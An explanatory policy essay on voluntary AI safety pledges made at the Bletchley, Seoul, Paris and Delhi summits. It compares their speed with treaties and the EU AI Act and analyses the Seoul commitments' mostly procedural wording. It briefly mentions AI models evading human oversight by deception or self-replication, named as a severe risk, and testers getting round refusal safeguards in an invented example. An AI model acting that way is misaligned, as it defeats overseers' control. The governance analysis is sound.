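# Voluntary company pledges at the international AI summits: how fast they came, what they bound, and how they reached the law

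## What have companies promised at the AI summits?

The AI summits are a series of international meetings on artificial intelligence, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. They bring together heads of government, ministers, academics, civil society groups and the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Governments have issued a joint declaration at each summit, and companies have made their own promises. The best known of these are the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies accepted at Seoul. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. A safety framework is a company's policy for assessing severe risks from its models and responding when they appear.

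The Seoul signatories defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models, according to the copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents. (A model is the trained program at the core of a product such as ChatGPT.) The definition is relative, so a model can fall outside it because rivals have built stronger ones. Six months earlier, governments had used a slightly wider definition in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which also included narrow, special-purpose systems whose capabilities could cause harm.

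A frontier AI company is one that develops such models. The usual examples are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The Seoul list also includes Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France, Cohere from Canada, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China.

### Why governments called a summit

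Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced the first summit on 7 June 2023. A week earlier, dozens of leading experts had warned that AI might endanger humanity as pandemics or nuclear weapons do. Sunak had met the chief executives of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic in May, according to the UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), and he wanted the summit to agree on ways to evaluate and monitor the most serious risks.

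Sunak set out his wider approach that October in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023). He said that only the developers were testing the safety of AI, and that governments should not rely on companies "marking their own homework". He also refused to rush into regulation, partly on principle and partly because he doubted that anyone could write sensible laws for something nobody yet fully understood. These positions left him few options, and he chose two: agreements with the companies and a public AI Safety Institute to test models. He justified the summit separately, on the ground that AI does not respect borders, so Britain could not deal with it alone.

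The Bletchley meeting was small, with about 150 attendees according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, took part, along with the European Union. Sunak had defended the invitation to China in his speech, arguing that no serious strategy could leave out a leading AI power.

### From the White House to Geneva

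The first company promises came before any summit. On 21 July 2023 President Biden brought seven American companies to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They accepted eight voluntary commitments. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) reproduces the White House fact sheet that sets them out in full. The companies promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and to share information about risks. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run a copy of the model. The remaining commitments were to help outsiders report vulnerabilities, develop ways to mark AI-generated content, report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do, prioritise research on societal risks, and build AI that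 helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Eight more companies joined in September. The White House, in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), called the commitments "an important bridge to government action" and said that an executive order was coming. The July list set no deadline and no level of danger at which a company would have to stop, but all eight of its items reappear, lightly reworded, among the best practices that the Seoul signatories endorsed ten months later.

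For Bletchley, the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, made the more specific request that leading developers write down their safety policies. Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta did so on 27 October 2023, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* (2023), and Inflection followed soon after. The government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) listed the nine areas it had asked about. The area that mattered most for later events was "responsible capability scaling", in which a company decides in advance which risks it will monitor, whom it will notify if they appear, and at what level of dangerous capability it will slow down or pause until it has better safeguards. The safety framework grew from this idea. Researchers at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence scored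 the policies area by area, giving Anthropic 82% and Amazon 58%, and noted that only Anthropic had yet published a scaling policy.

At the Bletchley summit itself, a group of developers promised access to their next generation of models. They agreed with ten countries and the EU to collaborate on testing those models, before and after release, for risks to national security, safety and society. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the governments and companies involved, but not China, which had joined the Bletchley Declaration the day before.

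On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced the Seoul commitments, in which sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks before the Paris summit, just under nine months later. Each framework was to set thresholds, the levels of risk that the company would regard as intolerable without adequate safeguards. In the extreme case, a signatory would not develop or deploy a model at all. The next day, ministers from 27 nations and the EU agreed to develop proposals for shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The Chinese government sent representatives to Seoul but did not join that statement, so a Chinese company that signed the commitments had promised more on thresholds than its government had. Four more companies accepted the commitments later, and the British government last updated its list on 7 February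 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened.

By then the focus had shifted. President Macron's AI Action Summit drew more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, and France used it to announce more than €109 billion of investment, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. In their statement, the leaders praised the earlier summits for their work on safety cooperation but only took note of the voluntary commitments launched there (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign it. The summit had been meant as an occasion to compare the companies' frameworks. CSIS found that many of the Seoul signatories had met the deadline, but that none of them presented a framework at the event and they used the stage to show new products.

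The New Delhi summit of February 2026 went further in the same direction. It admitted some 300,000 people, and Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), whose contributors attended, describes it as more of a trade show than a policy conference. The United States, China and the EU all endorsed a Delhi Declaration that refers to voluntary and non-binding frameworks, and AI companies made further voluntary commitments. The next summit will be in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, with the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) from BAKOM, the Swiss communications office. The United Arab Emirates is to host the 2028 summit, as Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026) reports.

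### Treaties, soft law and pledges

Three sorts of promise run through this history, and they differ in who makes them, to whom, and what happens when someone breaks one.

A treaty is an agreement between states, negotiated by their governments. Each state ratifies it by its own procedure, often a vote in parliament, and is then bound by it under international law. If one state breaks the treaty, the others can demand reparation, suspend their own obligations in return or, where the treaty allows it, go to court. Treaties rarely bind companies directly, so a state that joins one usually has to pass domestic rules that do. No summit has produced a treaty, though at Bletchley the UK and other nations welcomed negotiations on a treaty about AI, human rights and democracy. Those negotiations were then under way at the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU.

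States also make promises to one another that they do not mean to be legally binding. Lawyers call such texts soft law, and the summit declarations are examples. At Seoul, the leaders of ten countries and the EU affirmed their "common dedication" to cooperation on AI (Australian Government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). A government that ignores such a declaration will face criticism from the other signatories and perhaps from its own voters, but no legal claim. The prospect of criticism can still make a government careful about signing. British officials turned down the Paris statement partly because they found it unclear on global governance, which suggests they thought the wording mattered.

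Companies make these pledges to the governments that announce them and, through those governments, to the public, but neither gains a contractual right to enforce them. The consequences of a breach therefore depend on how others react. Journalists may report it, customers and staff may object, and legislators may decide that a law is needed. Under the Seoul commitments, no outside body judges whether a signatory has complied, and there is no penalty for non-compliance.

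The same looseness makes pledges quick to adopt. They need no ratification or domestic statute, and developers can accept them without their governments agreeing with one another. In May 2024, Zhipu.ai and OpenAI could accept identical wording without Beijing and Washington having to reach an agreement.

### The claim for the pledges

Supporters of the summit pledges can make a strong case that companies delivered within months what treaties could not. In July 2023 seven American firms promised, in general terms, to test their models before release. Ten months later sixteen firms from several continents had agreed to state in advance the point at which they would stop, and to do so publicly by a fixed date. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research non-profit that evaluates frontier models, counts twelve companies with published policies, up from none before September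 2023. Over the same period the governments at the summits had only agreed to work on proposals. The most ambitious version of the case is that the pledges also prepared the way for law by giving legislators a working model of what to require.

People close to the process made both halves of this argument on the day of signing, in the UK government's press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, expected the commitments to speed up shared standards, help the public judge individual companies and inform policy. Dan Hendrycks, safety adviser to xAI, thought they would help lay the foundation for domestic regulation. These are forecasts collected by the host government, several of them from signatories, so they show what supporters hoped for but are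 not evidence that it happened. Even in this release, Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award winner who led the summits' scientific report, added that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany the voluntary commitment.

A signatory could meet the Paris deadline by publishing a document it had written itself. A treaty takes longer to obtain, but it creates an obligation that others can invoke. The speed of the pledges is impressive only to the extent that the documents constrain what companies do, and that constraint is limited in three ways.

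One problem with the pledges is the lack of enforcement. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of the four major developers that had agreed at Bletchley to open their models for testing before release had not yet given the British institute access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). The agreement gave the government no power to insist. Several participants at Bletchley had already suggested that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal footing. After the Seoul summit, Jamie Moles, a manager at the security firm ExtraHop, called the new commitments "a classic case of empty promises" in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

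Each signatory also sets its own threshold for intolerable risk and judges whether its model has reached it. It should take input from trusted actors, including its home government "as appropriate", and explain how it arrived at the threshold, whether a figure or a description. Outsiders can criticise a lax threshold but cannot impose a stricter one. Sunak had argued for government testing of models because he did not want companies to mark their own homework, but the Seoul text lets them set the standard as well as judge their own results.

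Finally, the signatories may let their approaches "evolve", provided that they announce the changes publicly and give reasons. This is defensible, because the science of measuring dangerous capabilities was young in 2024, and a threshold fixed that year might have proved useless or counterproductive by the next. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at the University of Toronto, praised the commitments for this flexibility. But a company that revises a threshold because a model is about to cross it complies just as fully as one that revises it because it has learned something, so long as it publishes an explanation.

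## How much faster were pledges than treaties?

Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments on 21 May 2024, 202 days after the Bletchley summit opened. They had until the Paris summit, which opened 265 days later, to publish a framework. Bletchley to Paris took 467 days in all. The Council of Europe's convention on AI took 885 days to get from its first negotiating session to its first signatures, and it is still not in force.

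Signing is the easiest step to time. After that, a pledge has to result in a published document and then in a change to what a company does with its models. The pledges' lead over treaties at signing shrinks at each later step.

Even the 202-day figure depends on the starting date, because the companies had been making related promises since the White House list of 21 July 2023. The count is 305 days from that list and 349 days from 7 June 2023, when Sunak announced the first summit. By any of these counts, the companies signed within a year.

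The 265 days are the time the companies allowed themselves to publish, and the time they actually took is harder to determine. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when they signed, so they met the deadline immediately. Eight of the 20 eventual signatories had not published one by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

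### The Council of Europe's convention

The convention obliges its parties to keep the development and use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A committee of government representatives began work on it in Rome on 4 April 2022, as the Council of Europe's *Inaugural Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2022) records. A predecessor body had begun preparatory work in December 2019, according to the Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)*.

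*Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*, from TRT World, reports that the Council's 46 member states negotiated the treaty with the EU and 11 other states, including the United States and the Vatican. Foreign ministers adopted the text on 17 May 2024, four days before the companies signed their pledges at Seoul. LexBlog reports that the treaty opened for signature on 5 September 2024, when the EU, the United Kingdom, the United States and seven other states signed it.

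Since then progress has been slow. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member, so its ratification does not count towards those three. The convention comes into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, which starts with the fifth ratification. If four more parties ratified in October 2026, it would come into force on 1 February 2027, almost five years after the talks opened.

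Some of the delay is procedural. Before the EU could ratify, for example, the European Parliament had to consent, which it did by 455 votes to 101, according to Newsbeast's *Το Ευρωκοινοβούλιο υπερψήφισε την πρώτη διεθνή, νομικά δεσμευτική συνθήκη*. A national government may also have to consult across ministries and complete a legal review. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026, Hungarian for roughly "easy to sign, harder to keep") adds a political reason. Once the convention is in force, its parties will meet regularly to interpret it and monitor how each applies it. Governments that treat AI as industrial strategy and national security may hesitate to start that process while their competitors stay outside it.

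Portfolio draws on the work of the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law". It has the form of a binding treaty but so far works mainly as a signal. States gain some reputation by signing and can put off the more demanding steps. A signature still has some legal effect, because Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires a signatory, until it ratifies, to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The Seoul signatories took on no equivalent legal duty.

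The convention is also hard to compare with a company pledge, because each party chooses how to deal with private actors. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles to them, while the EU will do so through the AI Act, which it had already passed. The convention therefore adds few burdens or benefits for an AI company in Europe beyond those of the Act.

### Other texts of the same period

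The convention is the slowest case, so comparing Seoul with it alone exaggerates how unusual Seoul was. The table lists the main alternatives, with each interval counted from the start date shown.

| Text | Start | Agreement | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima code of conduct | May 2023, G7 summit | 30 October 2023 (about five months) | Voluntary |
| Seoul commitments | 1 November 2023, Bletchley opens | 21 May 2024 (202 days) | Voluntary; frameworks were due by 10 February 2025 |
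| UN General Assembly resolutions on AI | No formal opening | 21 March 2024 and 1 July 2024 | Not binding |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | 22 September 2024, Global Digital Compact | 26 August 2025 (338 days) | A forum for discussion, with no power to bind |
| Council of Europe convention | 4 April 2022, first committee session | Adopted 17 May 2024 (774 days); opened for signature 5 September 2024 (885 days) | 21 signatories, one ratification, not in force |
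| EU AI Act | 21 April 2021, Commission proposal | 13 June 2024 (1,149 days) | Binding law, in force since 1 August 2024 |

The G7 code, a list of actions for organisations that develop advanced AI, took less time than the Seoul commitments, and the G7 published it two days before Bletchley opened. But governments wrote it, and no company signed it. According to the text published by the Australian Government, the leaders at Seoul were still promising to support its "operationalisation". They also welcomed the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which member states had adopted by consensus two months earlier.

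The Global Dialogue shows that even a text without legal force can take a long time to agree. UN member states decided to create it in September 2024, but they took another eleven months to settle its terms, and they set its first meeting for Geneva in July 2026. Although they were only organising a conversation, the process was slow because so many governments had to accept the format, whereas the Seoul pledges needed the agreement of sixteen companies and two host governments.

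The EU AI Act took the longest to agree of the texts in the table, but it became binding on a known date. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, and the Council of the EU gave it final approval on 21 May 2024, the day the companies signed at Seoul. It came into force that August (Brown 2024, *New Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*). Its binding duties for the makers of general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, only about six months after the companies' deadline in Paris.

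### Was it the summits' fastest result?

The summits also produced institutions and research, some of which came sooner. Sunak launched the British AI Safety Institute at Bletchley, and the United States announced its own institute during the same two days. The British institute was further along because it grew out of a government taskforce set up earlier in 2023.

The governments at Bletchley also commissioned an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, led by Yoshua Bengio. The interim version appeared on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul signature, and the full version on 29 January 2025, twelve days before the companies' deadline. Dozens of researchers from many countries had to agree on the contents, so the report was arguably harder to produce quickly than the companies' pledges.

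The network of safety institutes began at Seoul on the same day as the company pledges, when the leaders of ten countries and the EU stated a "shared ambition" to develop it. Its members first met 183 days later, in San Francisco on 20 November 2024. Here too the governments moved faster than the companies were required to, since the companies had a 265-day deadline.

"Fastest" therefore does not hold for the summits' results as a whole, and it does not quite hold for company promises either. The White House list came together about two months after the administration announced its new efforts on AI, according to EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), and six companies had published safety policies at Donelan's request before Bletchley opened. The defensible claim is only that the Seoul commitments were the first summit text in which companies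 from several continents promised to publish thresholds by a fixed date, and that governments have produced nothing comparable since.

### Why it went quickly

Pledges were faster in large part because they needed no ratification and carried no penalties, so lawyers had less reason to fight over each phrase. *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, a 2023 law firm commentary in JD Supra, noted that binding American requirements "will take time to be finalized". Companies could act on a promise at once, and the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) said they were making its listed commitments "immediately".

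The other reason is that most of the content already existed. The eight best practices in the Seoul preamble follow the White House list in order and differ mainly in being shorter.

| Subject | White House, July 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) | Internal and external, covering misuse, societal risks and national security | Internal and external, for "severe and novel threats" |
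| Information sharing | Among companies and governments, on safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards | No partners or subjects named |
| Model weights | Investment in cybersecurity and safeguards against insider threats | The same |
| Flaws found by outsiders | Incentives to report them, including bug bounties | The same, without the bug bounties |
| AI-generated audio and images | Ways for users to recognise them, including watermarks | The same, without naming a method |
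| Public reporting | Capabilities, limitations and suitable uses, with effects on fairness and bias | The same, without fairness and bias |
| Research on societal risks | Including bias, discrimination and privacy | The same, without the examples |
| Use of AI for good | Society's greatest challenges | The world's greatest challenges |

Nine of the sixteen Seoul signatories had already accepted the American list that the preamble repeated, seven of them in July 2023 and two more, Cohere and IBM, that September. The seven newcomers were G42, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. Their signing usefully extended the list to companies in France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China, but did not add to its content.

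The new element at Seoul was the safety framework with its thresholds. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, the Seoul commitments drew inspiration from frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with a trial version in December. Google DeepMind published its own on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul commitments. The British press release at the end of the summit allowed for these earlier frameworks, saying that developers would publish theirs "unless they have already done so".

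The 202 days measure how long it took to gather signatures for ideas that leading companies had already written down, some of them in their own policies. The convention's 774 days from first session to adoption include the time 58 parties spent working out what to say. Treaty negotiators also borrow from earlier texts, though, and the pledges were useful in spreading the practice of three companies to sixteen.

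### Has anyone changed what they do?

The most important result of a pledge is a change in what companies do, and nobody can date such a change for the Seoul pledges. That would require showing that a company tested, delayed or withheld a model because of them. A company that already had a framework before May 2024 may have been cautious later for reasons unrelated to the summit, and a first framework written after the summit does not by itself prove that the company changed how it handled its models.

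The developers' testing promise at Bletchley is easier to time because it concerned a visible act. Most of the main developers had reportedly still not kept it by late April 2024, but in June Anthropic said it had given the British institute a new model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to test before release. One company had therefore changed its conduct within eight months of the promise.

Compliance with the central Seoul promise is harder to observe, because a company that keeps its models below its thresholds does nothing unusual. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is being careful or has set the thresholds high.

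Supporters of the pledges can fairly answer that the convention has done no more to change companies' conduct, since it binds no one yet. The AI Act is the stronger comparison, because after 2 August 2025 the makers of general-purpose models had legal duties whether or not they had volunteered for them. The start of those duties does not prove that any company behaved differently either, but from then on a regulator could ask companies about their conduct.

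### What became of the ministers' promise

The day after the companies signed at Seoul, government ministers agreed to develop proposals for shared risk thresholds, which they hoped to have ready before the Paris summit. They named two kinds of capability that could pose severe risks. One was meaningful help to non-state actors in making, obtaining or using chemical or biological weapons. The other was the ability or tendency to evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or replicating without permission.

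In the UK government press release, Donelan paired the companies' promise to set thresholds of risk beyond which they would not release their models with the countries' promise to "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe". Both promises had the same deadline, and the ministers made theirs as fast as the companies did.

Governments did not deliver their half. In January 2025, a few weeks before the Paris summit, The Future Society and its partners were still asking in a consultation report for the summit to supplement the companies' commitments with concrete thresholds, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Another proposal for governing frontier AI, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), also treated state-defined thresholds as a key next step for the summit series.

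A year after that, governments still had not taken this step. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) examined the goal ministers had set at Seoul and found that no one had published a single authoritative and universally accepted set of thresholds. That is a demanding standard, and governments may have exchanged drafts in private that would not meet it. But the ministers had promised only proposals, and the need for public ones was clear enough that these researchers, at the University of California, Berkeley, began designing their own method.

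In the meantime the companies took separate approaches. On cyberattacks, Jackson and colleagues found that Microsoft's framework depended on whether a model gave "meaningful uplift" to attackers of limited skill. Magic, a developer of coding models, set a measurable test of whether a model cut an expert attacker's cost of finding unknown software flaws at least tenfold. Meta defined its thresholds by outcomes, such as the automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network. xAI relied on a basic policy of refusing harmful requests and had no cyber threshold. Cohere and Naver acknowledged the risk but also set no threshold. A model that one signatory's framework treated as intolerable could therefore raise no concern under another's.

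Little had changed by September 2026, when Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, reported on a workshop of 22 experts. They described existing thresholds as largely qualitative or based on capabilities, and argued that a phrase such as "meaningful uplift" identifies the right worry but is too imprecise to enforce consistently. The ministers' 2024 phrase, a capability to "meaningfully assist" weapon-makers, has the same problem.

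The missing proposals also weaken the companies' pledge. The Seoul signatories agreed that their thresholds should align with relevant international agreements to which their home governments are party. If ministers had proposed shared thresholds and governments had then agreed on them, that clause could have referred to something definite. Without them, the obvious candidates are older agreements such as the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, which ban the weapons but set no limit that a company could apply to its model's capabilities.

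## Do the pledges govern procedure or results?

Governments have not published shared thresholds, so each Seoul signatory decides for itself how much risk is too much. Nearly everything the commitments require of a company before and after that decision is procedural.

A process commitment is a promise to follow a procedure, such as testing a model or publishing a policy, whatever the result. A substantive commitment is a promise about the result. An airline makes a process commitment when it promises to inspect its engines every 500 flying hours, and a substantive one when it promises never to fly with a cracked turbine blade. A promise is about process if a company could carry out every step with care, release a dangerous model anyway, and still have kept its word.

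### The eight paragraphs of the Seoul text

The Seoul text has a preamble and eight numbered paragraphs under three "outcomes". The first outcome, that organisations "effectively identify, assess and manage risks", sounds like a promise about results, but the paragraphs under it commit them to less. The table goes through these paragraphs in order, using the wording in AGORA's copy.

| Paragraph | What each company promised | Words that qualify the promise | Kind |
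|---|---|---|---|
| I | To assess risks across a model's life, including before deployment | "As appropriate", for assessment before and during training and again for the results of evaluations; "should consider", for what an assessment covers; "foreseeable" use and misuse | Process |
| II | To set thresholds for intolerable risk, assess whether a model has breached them and monitor how close it is | "Unless adequately mitigated"; "deemed"; "as appropriate", for input from home governments; "relevant" international agreements; "should", for consultation, explanation and examples | Process |
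| III | To "articulate" how it will choose and apply safeguards that keep risks within the thresholds | "Robust", with no definition, for security controls | Process |
| IV, opening | To set out what it will do if a model meets or exceeds a threshold, including going on only if the remaining risks would stay below it | "Only if they assess" | Process |
| IV, last sentence | Not to develop or deploy a model at all if safeguards cannot keep risks below the thresholds | "In the extreme"; "if mitigations cannot be applied" | Substantive |
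| V | To keep investing in its ability to do all this, and to contribute to best practice, standards and science | "Should include"; "as needed"; "take into account" | Process |
| VI | To adhere to paragraphs I to V, review its internal governance and assign people and money to the work | "Sufficient" resources | Process, apart from repeating the promise in IV |
| VII | To be open with the public about how it carries out paragraphs I to VI | "Except insofar as" openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a "disproportionate" degree; "should" and "as appropriate", for sharing more with trusted actors | Process |
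| VIII | To explain how outsiders take part in assessing its risks, its framework and its adherence to it | "If at all" | Process |

The phrase "as appropriate" appears four times, and each time the company decides what is appropriate. Under paragraph I, every signatory must assess a model before deploying it, but can choose whether to assess it before or during training as well. A company can therefore finish training a model before learning that the model has crossed a threshold.

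The wording also changes from "will" to "should". The companies "will" set thresholds, but they "should" take advice on them, explain how they chose them and give examples of intolerable risk. Lawyers usually read "should" as a recommendation, so a company that published a threshold without explaining it would have ignored a recommendation in a document that is itself voluntary.

Under paragraph III, a company need only "articulate" how it will choose and apply its safeguards, so it can comply even if they prove ineffective. Paragraph VIII is looser still, because the words "if at all" allow a company that consults no outsiders to comply by saying so.

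Some of these qualifiers are sensible. A full public account of how a model helped a tester break into a network could help real attackers, so paragraph VII needs some exception. A firm duty to consult a signatory's home government would achieve little if that government had no office with the expertise to comment on a threshold. But the company itself decides when nearly all of the qualifiers apply, so there are few points on which an outsider could show that it had broken its word.

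### The one promise about results

The last sentence of paragraph IV governs more than procedure. A company would break this promise if it found a model above its risk threshold, failed to reduce the risk and released the model anyway, even if it had carried out all its assessments faithfully.

The words "in the extreme" may simply describe the situation that follows, in which no safeguard is good enough. Or they may add a further condition, which would weaken the sentence because a company over its threshold could argue that its case was not extreme. The first reading is plainer, because the rest of the sentence states the condition in full.

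The phrase "if mitigations cannot be applied" raises a similar doubt, because a company might decide that an effective safeguard costs too much even though it could be applied. The pledge's preceding sentence covers this case by requiring the company's published process to allow further development and deployment only if the company judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold.

The promise is firmer on deployment than on development. A company has to test before it deploys, so it will know in time whether it must hold back. It can stop development in time only if it tests during training, and paragraph I leaves that testing to the company's discretion. The text defines frontier AI, home governments and thresholds but not deployment, so a company might also argue that using a model internally does not count as deployment.

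The UK government's press release summarised the one substantive promise made at Seoul as a commitment not to develop or deploy models "if the risks cannot be sufficiently mitigated". Under the commitments themselves, "sufficiently" is measured against a threshold that each company sets for itself under paragraph II, though a reader of the press release could easily assume a common standard. What the promise requires therefore depends on the process by which each company sets its threshold.

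### Two companies and one test result

For example, two invented companies, Alder and Birch, have trained equally capable models. Both run the same test, in which the model tries to break into 50 simulated corporate networks without human help. Each model succeeds on 20 of them, or 40%.

Alder's framework treats the risk of cyberattack as intolerable, unless adequately mitigated, once a model can break into 30% of the simulated networks. Alder reasons that an attacker could run thousands of copies of the model at once, so even a modest success rate would do great damage. Birch has set its threshold at 60%, reasoning that the test overstates the danger because real companies have security staff who respond to an intrusion, while the simulated networks have none. Both companies consulted their home governments, published their reasoning and gave examples, as paragraph II recommends.

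Each company then trains its model to refuse requests for help with attacks and monitors its users for suspicious behaviour. Testers find ways round these safeguards, and each model still breaks into 18 networks, or 36%. Alder has no other safeguards to try and its model remains above its threshold, so under paragraph IV it must not release the model or develop it further. Birch's model was below its threshold from the start, so Birch may sell it.

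Both companies have kept the Seoul commitments in full. Alder's restraint does little to protect real networks, because an attacker can use Birch's model instead. Alder also loses customers to Birch, whose product is at least as dangerous.

Even with a common threshold, the two companies could reach different decisions. Suppose both had written that a model is intolerable if it would add more than $1 billion a year to the damage from cyberattacks. The Seoul text allows this, because companies may define thresholds by estimates of risk as well as by capabilities, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model. But nobody has good data on attacks by an unreleased model. Alder's analysts might estimate $2 billion from the test result and Birch's $500 million, and Birch could again go ahead, because each company makes its own assessment. The shared thresholds that ministers promised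 at Seoul would have removed the difference between the companies' thresholds, but not the difference between their risk estimates.

Even so, the pledge has some effect in the example. Both frameworks are public, so a journalist or an official can compare 30% with 60% and ask Birch to defend its figure. If Birch's next model breaks into 65% of the networks, Birch's published standard will require it to hold the model back, unless it revises the standard first. The promise's worth therefore depends on how strict real companies' thresholds are and how often the companies revise them.

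### The case for regulating procedure

Governments often write rules about procedure into law, with good reason. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) sorted regulation by the stage of a firm's work at which the government steps in. Technology-based regulation requires particular equipment or methods. Performance-based regulation sets a result, such as a limit on workers' exposure to a chemical, and lets firms choose how to reach it. The third type, which they named management-based regulation, requires firms to plan by identifying their hazards, deciding how to control them, monitoring the controls and correcting what goes wrong.

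The Seoul commitments are voluntary, so they are not regulation. But most of their paragraphs commit firms to the same things a management-based rule would require, and the last sentence of paragraph IV resembles a performance standard whose level each firm sets itself.

Firms usually understand their own risks, and how to control them, better than a regulator does. A regulator can manage without that knowledge if it can measure results cheaply, because it can then set a limit and let firms work out how to meet it. It can also manage if firms all operate in much the same way with stable technology, because one prescribed method will suit them all. Where neither condition holds, Coglianese and Lazer found a strong theoretical case for making firms write their own plans.

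Frontier AI in 2024 fitted this description well. No instrument can measure the chance that a model will help someone cause a catastrophe, the way an inspector can measure a factory's emissions. Companies were also changing their models and safeguards so fast that a law naming a particular safeguard might have been out of date by the time it took effect. The signatories varied widely, from Anthropic to Samsung Electronics. The preamble refers to the "evolving state of the science", and governments that could not say where the danger began had reason to ask each company to work it out and publish the answer.

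The approach has other advantages. Managers and employees are more likely to see rules as reasonable, and so to follow them, if their own organisation wrote them. Firms can experiment and may find cheaper or better controls than a regulator would have prescribed. A duty to plan also makes a firm look for hazards it would otherwise not have paid to study. This may be the best argument for paragraph I of the Seoul text, since a company with a popular model has little commercial reason to find out whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

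### The case against

As Coglianese and Lazer recognized, a firm can follow a procedure exactly without lowering the risk. They assume that a firm's interests overlap only partly with the public's, since otherwise there would be no need to regulate. Firms therefore lack a motive, they argue, to spend money on public benefits or to reveal what they know. They warned that firms will probably not act on costly plans in ways that serve the public unless the regulator can make them take public goals seriously in their plans and then carry the plans out.

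The American rules they studied deal with this problem to different degrees. Since 1996 the US Department of Agriculture has required meat and poultry processors to identify the points in production where contamination can occur and set a limit for each. The firms choose the limits themselves, much as the Seoul signatories choose their thresholds. But government inspectors can read the plan and the records, take samples and make their own measurements. The plan needs no prior approval, but a firm breaks the law if its plan falls short of the requirements or if it ships contaminated food. The Environmental Protection Agency likewise sends inspectors to chemical plants unannounced to check whether firms have followed their own accident plans.

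Massachusetts took a lighter approach to toxic chemicals. Its Toxic Use Reduction Act requires firms that use large quantities to analyse where the chemicals go and write a plan to use less, which a state-authorised planner must certify. Firms do not have to carry out the plan, and the public cannot see it. The state hopes that firms will find worthwhile savings through the analysis.

The Seoul commitments are stronger than the Massachusetts law on two points, because signatories promise to follow what they write and to publish it. They are much weaker than the meat rules, because no inspector checks the plan or tests the product. In an earlier working paper with the same main title, Coglianese and Lazer (2001) described management-based regulation as shifting discretion from the regulator to the firm, with the government still providing the guidelines by which others judge the firm's management.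 In *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations*, Coglianese and Nash described the government as a "meta-regulator" that directs firms to regulate themselves but keeps the power to decide whether they do so adequately. Governments kept no such power at Seoul. The literature therefore supports the kind of rule that the companies accepted, but not leaving the supervision to them.

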